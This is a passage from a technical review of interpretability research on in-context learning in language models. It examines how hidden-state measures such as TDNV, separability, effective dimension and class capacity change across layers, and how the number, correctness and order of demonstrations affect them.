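Here $a$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, which measures how sharply the loss responds to a small change in it. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The product of $a$ and $g$ is roughly how much the loss would change if the connection were removed, provided that the loss responds in proportion to the weight. A connection therefore scores highly only if the model uses it and the answer depends on it.

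Jiang and colleagues averaged the maps over three groups of layers. In layers 1 to 14, the strongest connections ran within demonstrations, from inputs to their labels. In layers 15 and 16, they shifted towards the final token. From layer 17 onwards, connections within demonstrations were weaker, and the strongest connections linked the query to the final token.

This sequence resembles the proposed division of labour. The model first relates each input to its output, then gathers the results at the query position and finally processes the query. The sequence also supports the possibility that much of the task inference takes place at the demonstration tokens, where measuring TDNV at the final arrow cannot detect it.

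But the sequence does not match the curve exactly. The states at the final arrow start out identical and can form a separate cluster for each task only after information about the demonstrations arrives. If nearly all of it arrived in layers 15 and 16, TDNV should stay high until then and drop abruptly. Jiang and colleagues instead describe a progressive decline over the early layers, so some of the information must reach the arrow earlier. An average over 14 layers could easily hide this. Their appendix contains a saliency map for every layer, drawn from prompts with three demonstrations. Measuring the share of saliency that reaches the final token in each map would allow a direct comparison with TDNV.

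The formula can also miss important connections. It adds up the heads' products of weight and derivative before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects cancel. If one head has a weight of 0.3 and a derivative of −2, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a derivative of 6, their products are −0.6 and 0.6, and the connection scores zero although both heads matter. The derivatives also shrink towards zero when the model is almost certain of the correct answer, which is likely on easy letter tasks. The maps leave out the feed-forward networks, and they can't be computed for Mamba because it has no attention weights.

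Saliency is often used as supporting evidence in this area. For example, Dong et al. (2026) use it alongside plots of model parameters in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. Testing whether the model needs a particular connection requires experiments that block that connection.

### How far the sample reaches

All ten tasks involve letters or short lists, follow an exact rule, and have a one-character answer. Several are variants of others, such as "first item" and "first item in uppercase". Because the tasks are so similar, the sample is much stronger evidence that the curve recurs across models than that it recurs across kinds of task.

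The alphabet also limits how much the demonstrations can vary. A letter task has at most 26 different input-output pairs. If the 15 demonstrations in a prompt are all different, any two prompts for the task share at least four pairs, and on average nearly nine, so the hundred prompts are partly reorderings of the same pairs. This overlap probably keeps the variance low in every layer, so it may not create the U shape. But it makes the curve weaker evidence of how a model summarises a task such as judging the tone of a film review, where two prompts need not share any demonstrations.

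There is some reason to expect such tasks to differ. Wang and colleagues compared 17 fact-retrieval datasets with 16 that require understanding a passage, such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. For the second group, the heads that carried function vectors were less concentrated, and adding their outputs to zero-shot prompts had less consistent effects. In most of the models, the two groups also relied on largely different heads. Letter tasks are closer to fact retrieval, because once the rule is known, the query and the model's own knowledge are enough to produce the answer. The sample may therefore favour the tasks that a model can most easily summarise in one vector.

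Longer answers pose a further problem because the model has to apply the task again at each new token, and the final arrow is only the position from which it predicts the first. The compact state might persist, or the model might form a new one at each step. *One Task Vector is not Enough*, a large-scale study by Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), found signs that models spread knowledge of a task over several specific vectors, which a single measurement at the arrow would not capture.

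The models are also old and mostly small. GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia and Mamba from 2023, and the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder papers from 2024. The closest evidence from a larger model comes from *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which examined the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. In a task where the text followed the structure of a grid, lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens left the representation in layer 2 of 46 unchanged but reorganised the representations in layers 22 and 44. For word tasks with demonstrations, such as antonyms and capitals, the study measured how straight a path the hidden states follow across tokens rather than their spread across prompts. The findings fit the idea that context has reshaped the hidden states by the middle of the model, but the study did not test for a U-shaped TDNV curve.

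The agreement between TDNV and the two accuracy curves also does not show that compactness causes a task vector to work. Many properties of a network change with depth, and two of them can change direction at the same layer without affecting each other. Jiang and colleagues describe this agreement for DeepSeek-Coder-7B on letter tasks, list tasks and a mixture of both, but these are only two separate observations because the mixture reuses the same tasks.

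As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a TDNV curve, whether for newer models, longer answers or tasks in ordinary language. The abstract of the ICLR version, *From Compression to Expression*, still describes the pattern as consistent across "diverse tasks" and "contemporary" models. Jiang and colleagues' project page listed the code as "coming soon" in October 2025. Anyone repeating the experiment without the code would have to choose the query letter and whether to sum or average the pair ratios.

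## Other measurements of the same layers

If early layers compress a task and later layers express it, other measures of the same hidden states should also change direction partway through the model. Yang and colleagues offer the closest comparison because they also divide in-context learning into two stages. They studied seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families, with 2 billion to 70 billion weights. They used six datasets of classification tasks in ordinary language instead of letter puzzles. In three, the model classifies single sentences, for example as positive or negative film reviews, and in the other three it decides whether one statement follows from another. Most prompts contained eight randomly chosen demonstrations, and most of the detailed results come from Llama2-70B.

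### Separability and alignment

In a task with two labels, A and B, the output layer has a vector for each label, $e_A$ and $e_B$. A label's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state $h$, so A outscores B when $(e_A - e_B)^\top h$ is positive. The boundary between the two labels is therefore a flat surface in the space of hidden states, at right angles to $e_A - e_B$.

A boundary at another angle might divide the states better. For any direction $u$, Yang and colleagues define separability as the fraction of the $n$ hidden states that fall on the correct side of the boundary at right angles to $u$:

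$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\#\{i : y_i = A,\; u^\top h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i : y_i = B,\; u^\top h_i < 0\}\Bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for query $i$. The maximum separability $S^*$ is the highest value that any direction achieves, and Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{accuracy} \le S^*$$

The model can answer a query correctly only if the hidden state lies on the correct side of the output layer's boundary, so its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best boundary. Accuracy reaches this limit if $e_A - e_B$ points in the direction that best separates the states and no other token outscores both labels. Yang and colleagues call the first condition directional alignment and the second output alignment.

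Suppose the best boundary would classify 95 of 100 reviews correctly. If the output layer's boundary lies at a different angle, it might put only 60 on the correct side. If an unrelated word then gets the highest score for 30 of those 60, accuracy is 30 per cent, although the hidden states contain nearly all the information needed for 95 per cent.

The theorem alone is not very informative in a space with so many dimensions. Yang and colleagues used at most 1,000 queries per dataset, and a hidden state in Llama2-70B has 8,192 entries. Unless the states are linearly dependent, some direction will divide 1,000 of them perfectly even if the labels are random, so $S^*$ is 1. They instead report a separability score, for which they train a linear classifier on half of the states and test it on the other half. Testing on new states makes the score informative, but the score is then no longer a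 strict upper limit on accuracy.

For output alignment they use early-exit accuracy. They estimate directional alignment in several ways, including the share of the total variance that lies along $e_A - e_B$, and the gap between the two label means along that line relative to the spread within each label. They also calculate the effective dimension,

$$D = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

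where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction of the states. If the states vary equally in ten directions, $D$ is 10. If nearly all of the variance lies along one line, $D$ is close to 1.

### Separation first, alignment later

In the early layers of Llama2-70B, separability rose quickly while directional alignment stayed low. Separability then levelled off, and all the measures of directional alignment rose sharply together. Effective dimension increased at first, then began to fall when alignment began to rise. Yang and colleagues report the same sequence in the other six models. They interpret the falling dimension as a sign that the states are concentrating along the directions the output layer uses to tell the labels apart.

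For film reviews, the change came abruptly between layers 20 and 21. Yang and colleagues passed the main directions of spread through the output layer to see which words they made most probable. At layer 20 these words were unrelated to the task, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most probable.

Three variations of the prompt left the sequence largely intact:

- Yang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 24 in steps of four. Between four and 24, separability barely changed, while alignment improved steadily and effective dimension fell.
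- Choosing the demonstrations most similar to each query, instead of random ones, raised both accuracy and alignment. Similar examples may often share the query's label, so the model could have gained simply by repeating the most common label in the prompt.
- Replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols such as @ and # lowered accuracy and flattened the late rise in alignment. Effective dimension still rose and then fell.

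With symbols, states can concentrate in fewer directions without a large improvement in alignment, although the two changes otherwise occur together. A falling dimension therefore does not by itself mean that the answer has become readable.

The last few layers partly reversed the trend by removing directions related to the labels and bringing back unrelated ones, and early-exit accuracy dropped slightly. If the same happens in letter tasks, it could contribute to the late rise in TDNV, though probably not to the part that begins around the middle of the model.

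### Shrinking early and shrinking late

Yang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the TDNV curve. TDNV falls in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while effective dimension does the opposite.

The two measures describe different sets of hidden states. In the letter experiments, the query is fixed, so the states within a task differ only because the demonstrations differ. In the film-review experiment, each prompt has a different query, and much of the spread comes from the reviews' content. Early layers could make the choice of demonstrations matter less while adding information about the review, in which case TDNV would fall and effective dimension would rise. Later layers could reduce each review to a verdict, which would lower the effective dimension again.

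The measures could also move in opposite directions for a single set of states, because one depends on the amount of variance and the other on how evenly it is distributed. Suppose the states vary in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The total variance and the effective dimension are then both 10. If the variance in one direction grows to 9 and the rest stay the same, the total rises to 18, but the effective dimension falls to 3.6. A late layer that pushed the states for two answers apart would have this effect.

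The second phases of the two accounts fit together well, but the first phases are harder to match. In both accounts, the answer becomes readable in the later layers, and Yang and colleagues add that this happens because the states line up with the output layer.

### The early layers without demonstrations

Yang and colleagues also ran the queries without demonstrations. Accuracy was 80 percentage points lower, but the separability scores were almost the same. They conclude that the model separates the queries by meaning with or without demonstrations, and that in-context learning helps mainly by improving alignment.

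If accuracy fell by 80 points without demonstrations, zero-shot accuracy was at most 20 per cent. Picking labels at random would score about 39 per cent on average over the six datasets. The model must therefore have done worse than guessing, most likely because it usually produced a word that was not one of the labels. Much of the benefit of the demonstrations may come from showing which words count as answers, which a model can learn without learning to recognize a positive review.

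The difference in queries weakens any claim that the two studies found the same early phase. Without demonstrations, the letter c gives the same hidden state whatever the intended task, so only the demonstrations can produce distinct task clusters, and a fall in TDNV reflects their influence. Positive and negative reviews are different texts, which the model can separate without any examples, so their early separability reflects the content of the query. Both studies describe two stages, but this similarity does not independently confirm that early layers compress the demonstrations.

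However, the zero-shot prompts contained some task information. The film-review template puts "Sentiment:" after the sentence, which nearly names the task. Zero-shot separability might be lower with a neutral cue such as an arrow.

Effective dimension did depend on the demonstrations. It rose and then fell across the layers when they were present, but rose through all the layers when they were absent. This fits the proposal by Cho and colleagues that in-context learning works by removing information.

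Researchers could measure TDNV with natural sentences to find out whether the model compresses the demonstrations in these tasks too. For example, the same line from a film review could follow either demonstrations that classify sentiment or demonstrations that distinguish opinion from fact. Both tasks would share a query, as in the letter experiments, but the correct answer would depend on the sentence's meaning.

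### Variance left after task and token

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* comes closer to isolating the effect of the demonstrations, because it measures the variance that remains among states with the same task and last token. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of sequence. The first contains rolls of a biased die, and each task is a different bias. The second contains inputs and outputs of a linear function, with some noise. The third comes from Markov chains, where the next token's probabilities depend on the current token, and each task is a different table of probabilities.

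The table gives the remaining variance at the end of the context, as a percentage of the total:

| Experiment | Layers measured | Remaining variance, from early to late layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.2, 2.1, 2.5, 1.7, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Markov chain | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.7, 7.1, 2.9, 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Linear function | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 7.5, 8.4, 6.1, 4.3, 4.0, 4.5 |

In each case the share rises slightly and then falls. Only the linear function shows any late increase, from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent. This may not be a real increase in spread. The inputs are continuous and the researchers fitted a straight-line relationship for each task, so any curved dependence on the input would count as remaining variance.

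The late rise almost disappears once the last token is taken into account. This supports attributing a late rise to the content of the query when queries vary, but it does not explain the late rise in the letter experiments, where the query was fixed. Certainty may explain the difference. The small transformers had seen long sequences and had only three tasks to choose from, so little doubt about the task remained by the end of the context. After 15 letter demonstrations, a language model's confidence in the answer may still vary between prompts. Recalculating TDNV from only the prompts that the model answers correctly and confidently would test this.

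### Combining the task with the query

A further result from these experiments is better evidence for an expression phase than the size of the spread. The researchers asked whether a hidden state is roughly the sum of a task part and a token part:

$$h \approx \mu + \theta_{\text{task}} + \nu_{\text{token}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. If the sum is accurate, changing the task shifts the hidden state in the same way for every token. Otherwise, the effect of the task depends on the token, which is called an interaction. One would expect an interaction if the model were combining a rule with a query.

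For the Markov chains, interaction accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the explained variance in the first layer and 51 per cent in the last. For the linear function, it grew to 12 per cent. For the die, it was 0.4 per cent in the last layer and never exceeded 1.3 per cent. The die is a useful control because its rolls are independent, so the model needs only the bias and has nothing to combine. The interaction became large only in the tasks where the answer depends on the task and the token together.

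The researchers then predicted the Markov model's hidden states from the task, the current token and the model's output scores. For each factor, they calculated how much it explained of the variance left unexplained by the other two. The task explained at most 5 per cent of this variance in the first two layers, about 70 per cent in the middle two and 42 per cent in the last. The share explained by the output scores rose from about 4 per cent to 86 per cent. Including the scores also accounted for nearly all of the late interaction. In this small model, then, the task is most distinct in the middle layers, and the prediction gradually becomes dominant.

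These experiments also show that a measure of compactness depends strongly on how one groups the states. In one version, the next token depended on the previous five tokens. When the researchers grouped the states by task and current token, 77 per cent of the variance remained, but only 2 per cent remained when they grouped them by task and the last five tokens. A researcher who tried only the first grouping might conclude that the model had not formed a compact state.

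Some tasks may not allow a compact state. In a fourth experiment, the researchers scattered a string of balanced brackets among random tokens and trained a model to near-optimal performance. At positions that required matching a bracket to one much earlier, almost all of the variance remained after they accounted for the string and its last three brackets. Accounting for the whole sequence of brackets so far left only about 3 per cent. The model predicted well by keeping the full history instead of a short summary. This suggests that compression depends on the task having a short summary, but it is not a counterexample to the two-phase account of in-context learning, because the sequence contains no worked examples.

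### Task structure in 12 pretrained models

The same study includes 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt contained 20 demonstrations of one of 12 word tasks, such as translating into French or giving an antonym. For each task, the researchers averaged the hidden states after the query. They then calculated what share of a new state's deviation from the overall mean lay in the space spanned by the 12 averages. A high share means the task accounts for much of the difference between states, so it corresponds roughly to a low TDNV.

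In every model this share rose through the early layers, peaked at between 51 and 70 per cent somewhere in the middle, and then declined. This is the best evidence so far that something like the U-shaped curve extends to newer models and to tasks with real words. Because the queries varied from prompt to prompt, the early rise is more informative than the late decline.

The peak did not track accuracy, though. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B had almost the same peak, at 57 and 55 per cent, but their median accuracies over the 12 tasks were 74 and 8 per cent. Accuracy means getting the first token of the answer right, and Llama's 8 per cent may partly reflect the prompt format. Even so, a strong task signal in the middle layers does not guarantee a correct answer.

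Gemma 3 4B was the most accurate model, at 80 per cent, and had the least distinctive task structure. Its task-structure score peaked at 70 per cent, but ordinary prose containing no task scored 38 per cent at the same layer, because all of the model's hidden states share a large common component. In most of the other models, prose scored close to zero. The researchers could still use Gemma's hidden state to identify the right task out of five every time, as in the other 11 models, so Gemma is not an example of successful in-context learning without distinct task states.

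### States with the same next word

The analogy with image classifiers suggests that a model's late hidden states should cluster tightly by answer. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) tested a related idea on encyclopedia text with 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. He grouped hidden states near the end of each model by the token that actually came next, then sorted similar tokens into ten categories.

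In 13 of the 14 models, differences between states followed by the same token made up 79 to 91 per cent of the variance, and differences between the ten categories made up 4 to 12 per cent. In the remaining model, GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case, the share from states followed by the same token was 69 per cent. The proportions showed no consistent trend with model size. Abrahao also calculated the ratio from which TDNV derives, using the categories in place of tasks, and found values between 2.6 and 9.9. By comparison, the minimum TDNV for the default model in the letter experiments was below 1.

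Abrahao argues that this variance stores information about the context and is not a sign of incomplete training. If the choice of a word within a category depends on the context, the hidden states have to differ enough to carry that dependence. For two-token categories, he proves a lower limit on the spread that is proportional to the context information needed for the choice.

A late rise in TDNV therefore looks less surprising than the comparison with image classifiers suggests, because a language model does not normally reduce its late states to one point per answer. But the shares probably exaggerate how far states differ when the model is making the same prediction. The word "the" may be almost certain after one phrase and one of many options after another, so two states with the same next token can encode quite different probabilities. In a letter task with a clear rule, the probabilities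 should be much more alike. The shares also come from a single late layer, so they cannot show whether the spread grew or shrank over the earlier layers.

### Ordinary text without demonstrations

A pattern that also appears in ordinary text would be weak evidence for a mechanism specific to in-context learning. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured how the dimension of hidden states changes across the layers of five models with about seven billion weights each. They recorded the hidden state of the last token in 20-token extracts from books, websites and encyclopedia articles.

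They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features needed to describe the states locally. They estimated it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, but in ten dimensions it multiplies the number by about 1,000. Intrinsic dimension can be much lower than effective dimension. For example, points along a curve that winds through ten dimensions have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but their effective dimension could be close to 10.

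In four of the models, Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension that began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak, usually smaller, appeared near the end. Untrained models had no peak, and shuffling the words kept the dimension low in every layer. At the first peak, the extracts had different nearest neighbours than at the input. From about this depth, classifiers trained on the hidden states became reasonably good at tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews.

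This is the opposite of a compression phase if compression means using fewer dimensions. It also complicates Yang and colleagues' claim that their two-stage pattern is a hallmark of in-context learning, because dimension rises and falls here without any demonstrations. Their zero-shot experiments showed no fall, but those experiments measured a different kind of dimension and each drew all its queries from one dataset. Measuring both kinds of dimension on the same prompts would show which difference matters.

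Another measure does fall in the middle layers of ordinary text. Queipo-de-Llano et al. studied this "compression valley" using school mathematics problems without demonstrations. They put the hidden states of all the tokens in one prompt into a matrix $X$ and calculated its entropy:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_j$ of the matrix describe how much of its total size lies in each direction. Entropy is low when a few directions dominate. In the models tested, it typically dropped within the first fifth of the layers and recovered near the end.

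The curve resembles the one for TDNV, but Queipo-de-Llano et al. traced its valley to the first token, whose vector becomes enormous in these layers. This cause has little to do with summarizing a task. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 200 others, it accounts for 99.98 per cent of the total squared length, so one direction dominates however the others are arranged. When the researchers prevented this vector from growing in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

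TDNV at the query position leaves out the first token's hidden state, so the valley is not evidence for or against the TDNV curve. The valley also begins at the same layer regardless of the input (always layer 5 in Pythia 410M, for example), whereas a change caused by inferring a task should depend at least somewhat on the task.

In the same experiments, classifiers trained on the hidden states with no demonstrations in the prompt performed best between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the models. In the larger models, early-exit accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60 per cent of the way through, then rose sharply. So useful content tends to appear before a readable answer even without demonstrations. The late rise in early-exit accuracy that Jiang and colleagues associate with expression may be a general property of language models, not one specific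 to in-context learning.

### Where the change falls

The studies place their turning points at different depths:

| Measure | Model or models | Position of the change (% of depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest TDNV (Jiang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | about 50 |
| Start of the surge in alignment (Yang and colleagues) | Llama2-70B, film reviews | about 26 |
| Highest share of variation due to task (*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*) | 12 pretrained models | 41–71 |
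| Peak in intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | Four models of 32 layers | about 20–63 |
| Peak in intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | OPT-6.7B | about 53–72 |
| Low entropy across tokens (Queipo-de-Llano et al.) | Several families | about 20–85 |

Most of these ranges include the middle of the model, but they are so wide that the overlap means little. The entries also mark different things, since one is a minimum, another is the start of a rise, and several are broad intervals.

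Several of the studies used Llama 3 8B, so their results on it can be compared more fairly. The share of variation due to task peaked at layer 13 of 32, within the broad peak in intrinsic dimension. The first token's vector was very large in almost every layer, so the compression valley covered nearly the whole model. The task measure and the valley therefore do not mark the same boundary.

The turning point also seems to depend on the task. Yang and colleagues found that it occurred at different layers for different datasets. In the Markov experiments, the hidden states best reflected the probabilities of the possible tasks at layer 3 when the next token depended on one or two earlier tokens, and at layer 4 when it depended on three. When prompts listed statements by one of three fictional personalities, the personality was already identifiable at layer 1 of a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion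 weights. The researchers suggest that a model can recognize a personality by pooling the statements, which takes very little computation. If so, the depth of the most compressed layer depends partly on how hard the task is to infer, and there is no reason to expect a fixed boundary even within a single model.

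## Changing the number, quality and order of demonstrations

Measurements on unchanged prompts can show that hidden states and accuracy vary together, but not what causes either to vary. If an experimenter adds or corrupts a demonstration, and the hidden states and accuracy both change, the change to the prompt must have caused both. This doesn't show that the change in hidden states caused the change in accuracy.

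### More demonstrations and repeated ones

When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations, K, TDNV fell at every layer and accuracy improved. They attribute the fall to changes in both parts of the ratio. As K grows, each task's vectors move away from the shared zero-shot starting point in a task-specific direction, and they scatter less around their mean. At the most compressed layer, their variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/K.

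Jiang and colleagues lengthened prompts with either new demonstrations or copies of existing ones. New demonstrations lowered the minimum TDNV and raised accuracy, while copies left both almost unchanged. The gain therefore does not come from a longer prompt or from repeating the format.

The small alphabet makes the fall in TDNV harder to interpret, because two prompts for the same task share more of their pairs as K grows, on average 19 per cent with five demonstrations and 58 per cent with 15. The prompts' hidden states might therefore become more alike even if the model extracted no general rule. The repetition experiment can't rule this out, because copying demonstrations does not increase the overlap between prompts. A task with thousands of possible examples, such as giving antonyms, would be a better test.

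### Wrong demonstrations

Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the correct pairs with wrong ones. Accuracy barely changed until about 40 per cent of the pairs were wrong, then fell quickly. TDNV rose at every layer as the share of wrong pairs grew, and its minimum passed 1 at about where accuracy began to drop. They conclude that the model tolerates noise as long as the task clusters remain distinct.

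With 15 demonstrations, a tolerance of 40 per cent noise means that the model can handle six wrong pairs alongside nine correct ones. If the wrong outputs are random letters, they rarely agree on any other rule. Even at 60 per cent noise, a given rival rule would fit an average of only about 0.35 pairs out of the nine wrong ones, while the true rule would fit all six correct pairs. An ideal rule-finder would still choose correctly, so the rapid decline beyond 40 per cent reflects a limit of the model, not a shortage of evidence in the prompt.

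The U-shaped curve disappeared when every output was unrelated to its input, but this was to some extent inevitable. If the prompts for all five tasks contain random pairs from the same alphabet, nothing distinguishes the tasks, so no model could form separate clusters. The intermediate noise levels are therefore more informative about the model.

Other tasks are much more sensitive to wrong demonstrations. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted one demonstration out of four to eight in two tasks. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which. The other uses invented words, so "zandolex" might mean purple in every demonstration except one, where it means blue. The share of wrong demonstrations, 12.5 to 25 per cent, was well within the range that the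 letter tasks tolerated. Yet across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 in the operator task.

The kind of error probably accounts for much of the difference. A wrong demonstration in the operator task follows a rule that the prompt lists as one of three options, so it is evidence for a specific alternative. When a corrupted demonstration turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed that demonstration's operator 81 per cent of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would have given about 50 per cent. The experiments also differ in the number of demonstrations, and Jiao and colleagues let the models reason in writing before answering, so comparing the two tolerances directly would be misleading.

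Jiao and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at each layer to detect whether a given operator appeared in the demonstrations. With one corrupted demonstration, the classifiers detected both the correct operator and the wrong one, most clearly between about layers 5 and 20. Early-exit probabilities for both operators stayed near zero until the late layers. In one set of results, the corrupted demonstration lowered the final probability of the correct operator from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong operator from zero to 0.22.

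This fits the idea that the answer becomes readable late, but it complicates the claim that early layers produce a compact summary of one task. In these prompts, the middle layers hold evidence for two tasks, and the model resolves the conflict later. However, the classifiers do not show that the model gives the wrong operator much weight in the middle layers. Their training examples included prompts in which only one of four demonstrations used the operator, so they learned to detect a single occurrence.

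### The position of an error

In the letter tasks, a wrong demonstration near the end of the prompt lowered accuracy more than one near the beginning and left a higher minimum TDNV at the final arrow. To find out how an error spreads, Jiang and colleagues also computed TDNV at the arrow inside every demonstration. They arranged the values in a grid of layers by arrows, with a separate grid for each error position (the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth demonstrations).

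Each arrow comes before its own output, so the state at the fourth arrow can draw on three complete demonstrations and a new input, like the query position of a three-demonstration prompt. The grid therefore shows how the representation of the task develops as the model reads more examples. A wrong output in the third demonstration can first affect the state at the fourth arrow, which is where TDNV rose most. The increase then faded as more correct demonstrations followed.

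Simple dilution would produce this fading. Suppose the first demonstration is wrong and the rest are correct. The wrong demonstration makes up all of the evidence available at the second arrow, half at the third and a ninth at the tenth. If the hidden state reflects something like an average over the demonstrations, the error matters less with each demonstration added.

But dilution cannot explain why late errors do more harm at the final arrow. A prompt with nine correct demonstrations and one wrong one contains the same evidence in any order, so a plain average would give the same result wherever the error appeared. The model must either give more weight to recent demonstrations or process later demonstrations differently depending on the earlier ones. The grid does not show which. Its columns are also not strictly comparable, because the input before each inner arrow varies between prompts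 while the final query is fixed. Comparing the same arrow with and without the error is safer.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) provides evidence that some attention heads do give more influence to recent demonstrations. In prompts with 12 demonstrations, the heads that retrieve labels gave the last position 0.5 to 0.85 nats more influence than the first, enough to multiply the odds of a label by about 1.6 to 2.3. A group of 24 other heads counteracted this effect. When the researchers disabled them, the model tended to choose whichever label came last. With those heads intact, reordering the demonstrations left the average margin between labels unchanged, but it shifted the margin by more than a nat in half of the individual prompts.

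An average can therefore hide a strong dependence on order, and the task means in TDNV could do the same. If two orderings of the same demonstrations give different hidden states, the difference counts as within-task variance. Measuring TDNV on reordered copies of one prompt would show how much of the spread comes from order rather than the choice of examples.

The effect of order varies between tasks. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier research in which reordering alone could raise or lower accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15 per cent. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same demonstrations. With many demonstrations, accuracy on classification tasks varied little between orders, but on reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations included worked solutions, the variation grew with the number of demonstrations. The two groups of tasks were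 tested on different models, which may explain some of the difference. If hidden states follow the same pattern, the steady fall in TDNV with K may not extend to reasoning tasks.

The model's familiarity with the task may matter too. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) tested 24 orderings for each of eight types of task and found that the preference for recent demonstrations was 43 per cent stronger when the model had little prior knowledge of the task. The rank correlation between prior knowledge and this preference was −0.49, which could easily arise by chance with only eight types of task.

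### Labels from the model's own representations

Letter tasks and operators are familiar from training, so a few demonstrations may only remind the model of a rule it already knows. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, designed classification tasks that are harder to recognise. They first ran a model on a set of sentences and averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens at one layer. They then chose a direction $w$ in the space of these averages and labelled each sentence $i$ according to which side of the midpoint it fell on:

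$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w^\top h_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average for the sentence. The difficulty depends on the direction $w$. One direction came from a classifier trained to predict the dataset's own labels, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the sentences vary along them. Xiong and colleagues used components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. The first few reflect major differences in how the model represents the sentences, while the 512th reflects a tiny difference that may have no obvious meaning.

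They tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion weights, and took the labels from five layers in each. Every prompt contained a sequence of 500 labeled sentences. They read the model's prediction just before each label to track accuracy from no examples to nearly 500. They ran each sequence again with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so that a general preference for one digit would not raise accuracy. The prompt told the model that it was a human subject in a brain-activity experiment and that the labels were its "neural activation" scores. Ordinary classification prompts might give different results.

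Accuracy rose with the number of examples, faster and further for the dataset's own labels and the first few components than for components 32, 128 and 512. Even hundreds of examples did not compensate when the sentences hardly varied along the direction that defined the labels. A rule can be almost impossible for a model to learn from its prompt even if it is perfectly consistent and simple to state in terms of that model's hidden states.

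### Tighter and more separate classes

Xiong and colleagues measured how the two classes of sentences were arranged in the final layer as the examples accumulated. One of their measures, capacity, describes how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes. For class $c$, it starts from a random direction $g$ and finds the smallest change that puts every point $s$ of the class on the same side:

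$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c} = \mathbb{E}_g\Bigl[\min_v \|v - g\|_2^2\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to } v^\top s \le 0 \text{ for every } s \text{ in the class}$$

A compact class needs only small corrections and has a high capacity $\alpha_c$. If the class were a single point, half of all directions would need no correction and the capacity would be 2. The measured capacities were a few hundredths, so the classes were far from being single points.

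The other measures were the radius of each class, the number of dimensions it spreads over, and a signal-to-noise ratio. When the classes have equal variance, the signal is the squared distance between their means divided by that variance. This is the reciprocal of the pair ratio in TDNV, with classes in place of tasks. The noise is greater when the classes vary along the line between their means or share their main directions of spread.

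On the easy directions, capacity and the signal-to-noise ratio rose with the number of examples, while radius and dimension fell. On the hard directions, capacity stayed low, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed near zero, and radius and dimension changed little or rose slightly. Radius is relative to the distance between a class's mean and the overall mean, so it could fall because the classes moved apart rather than because they contracted, and the same is true of TDNV.

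The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy. The first column of results covers all eight models on one set of moral judgements, and the second covers Qwen3-4B on five datasets.

| Measure | Eight models, one dataset | One model, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

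The correlations in the first column are strong, but they combine very different conditions. Each data point is one combination of model, direction, source layer and number of examples. Easy directions with many examples have high accuracy and well-separated classes, while hard directions have neither. The correlation could therefore be high even if the arrangement of the classes did not affect the answers. The evidence would be more convincing if, for one direction and a fixed number of examples, prompts with better-separated classes also gave more correct answers.

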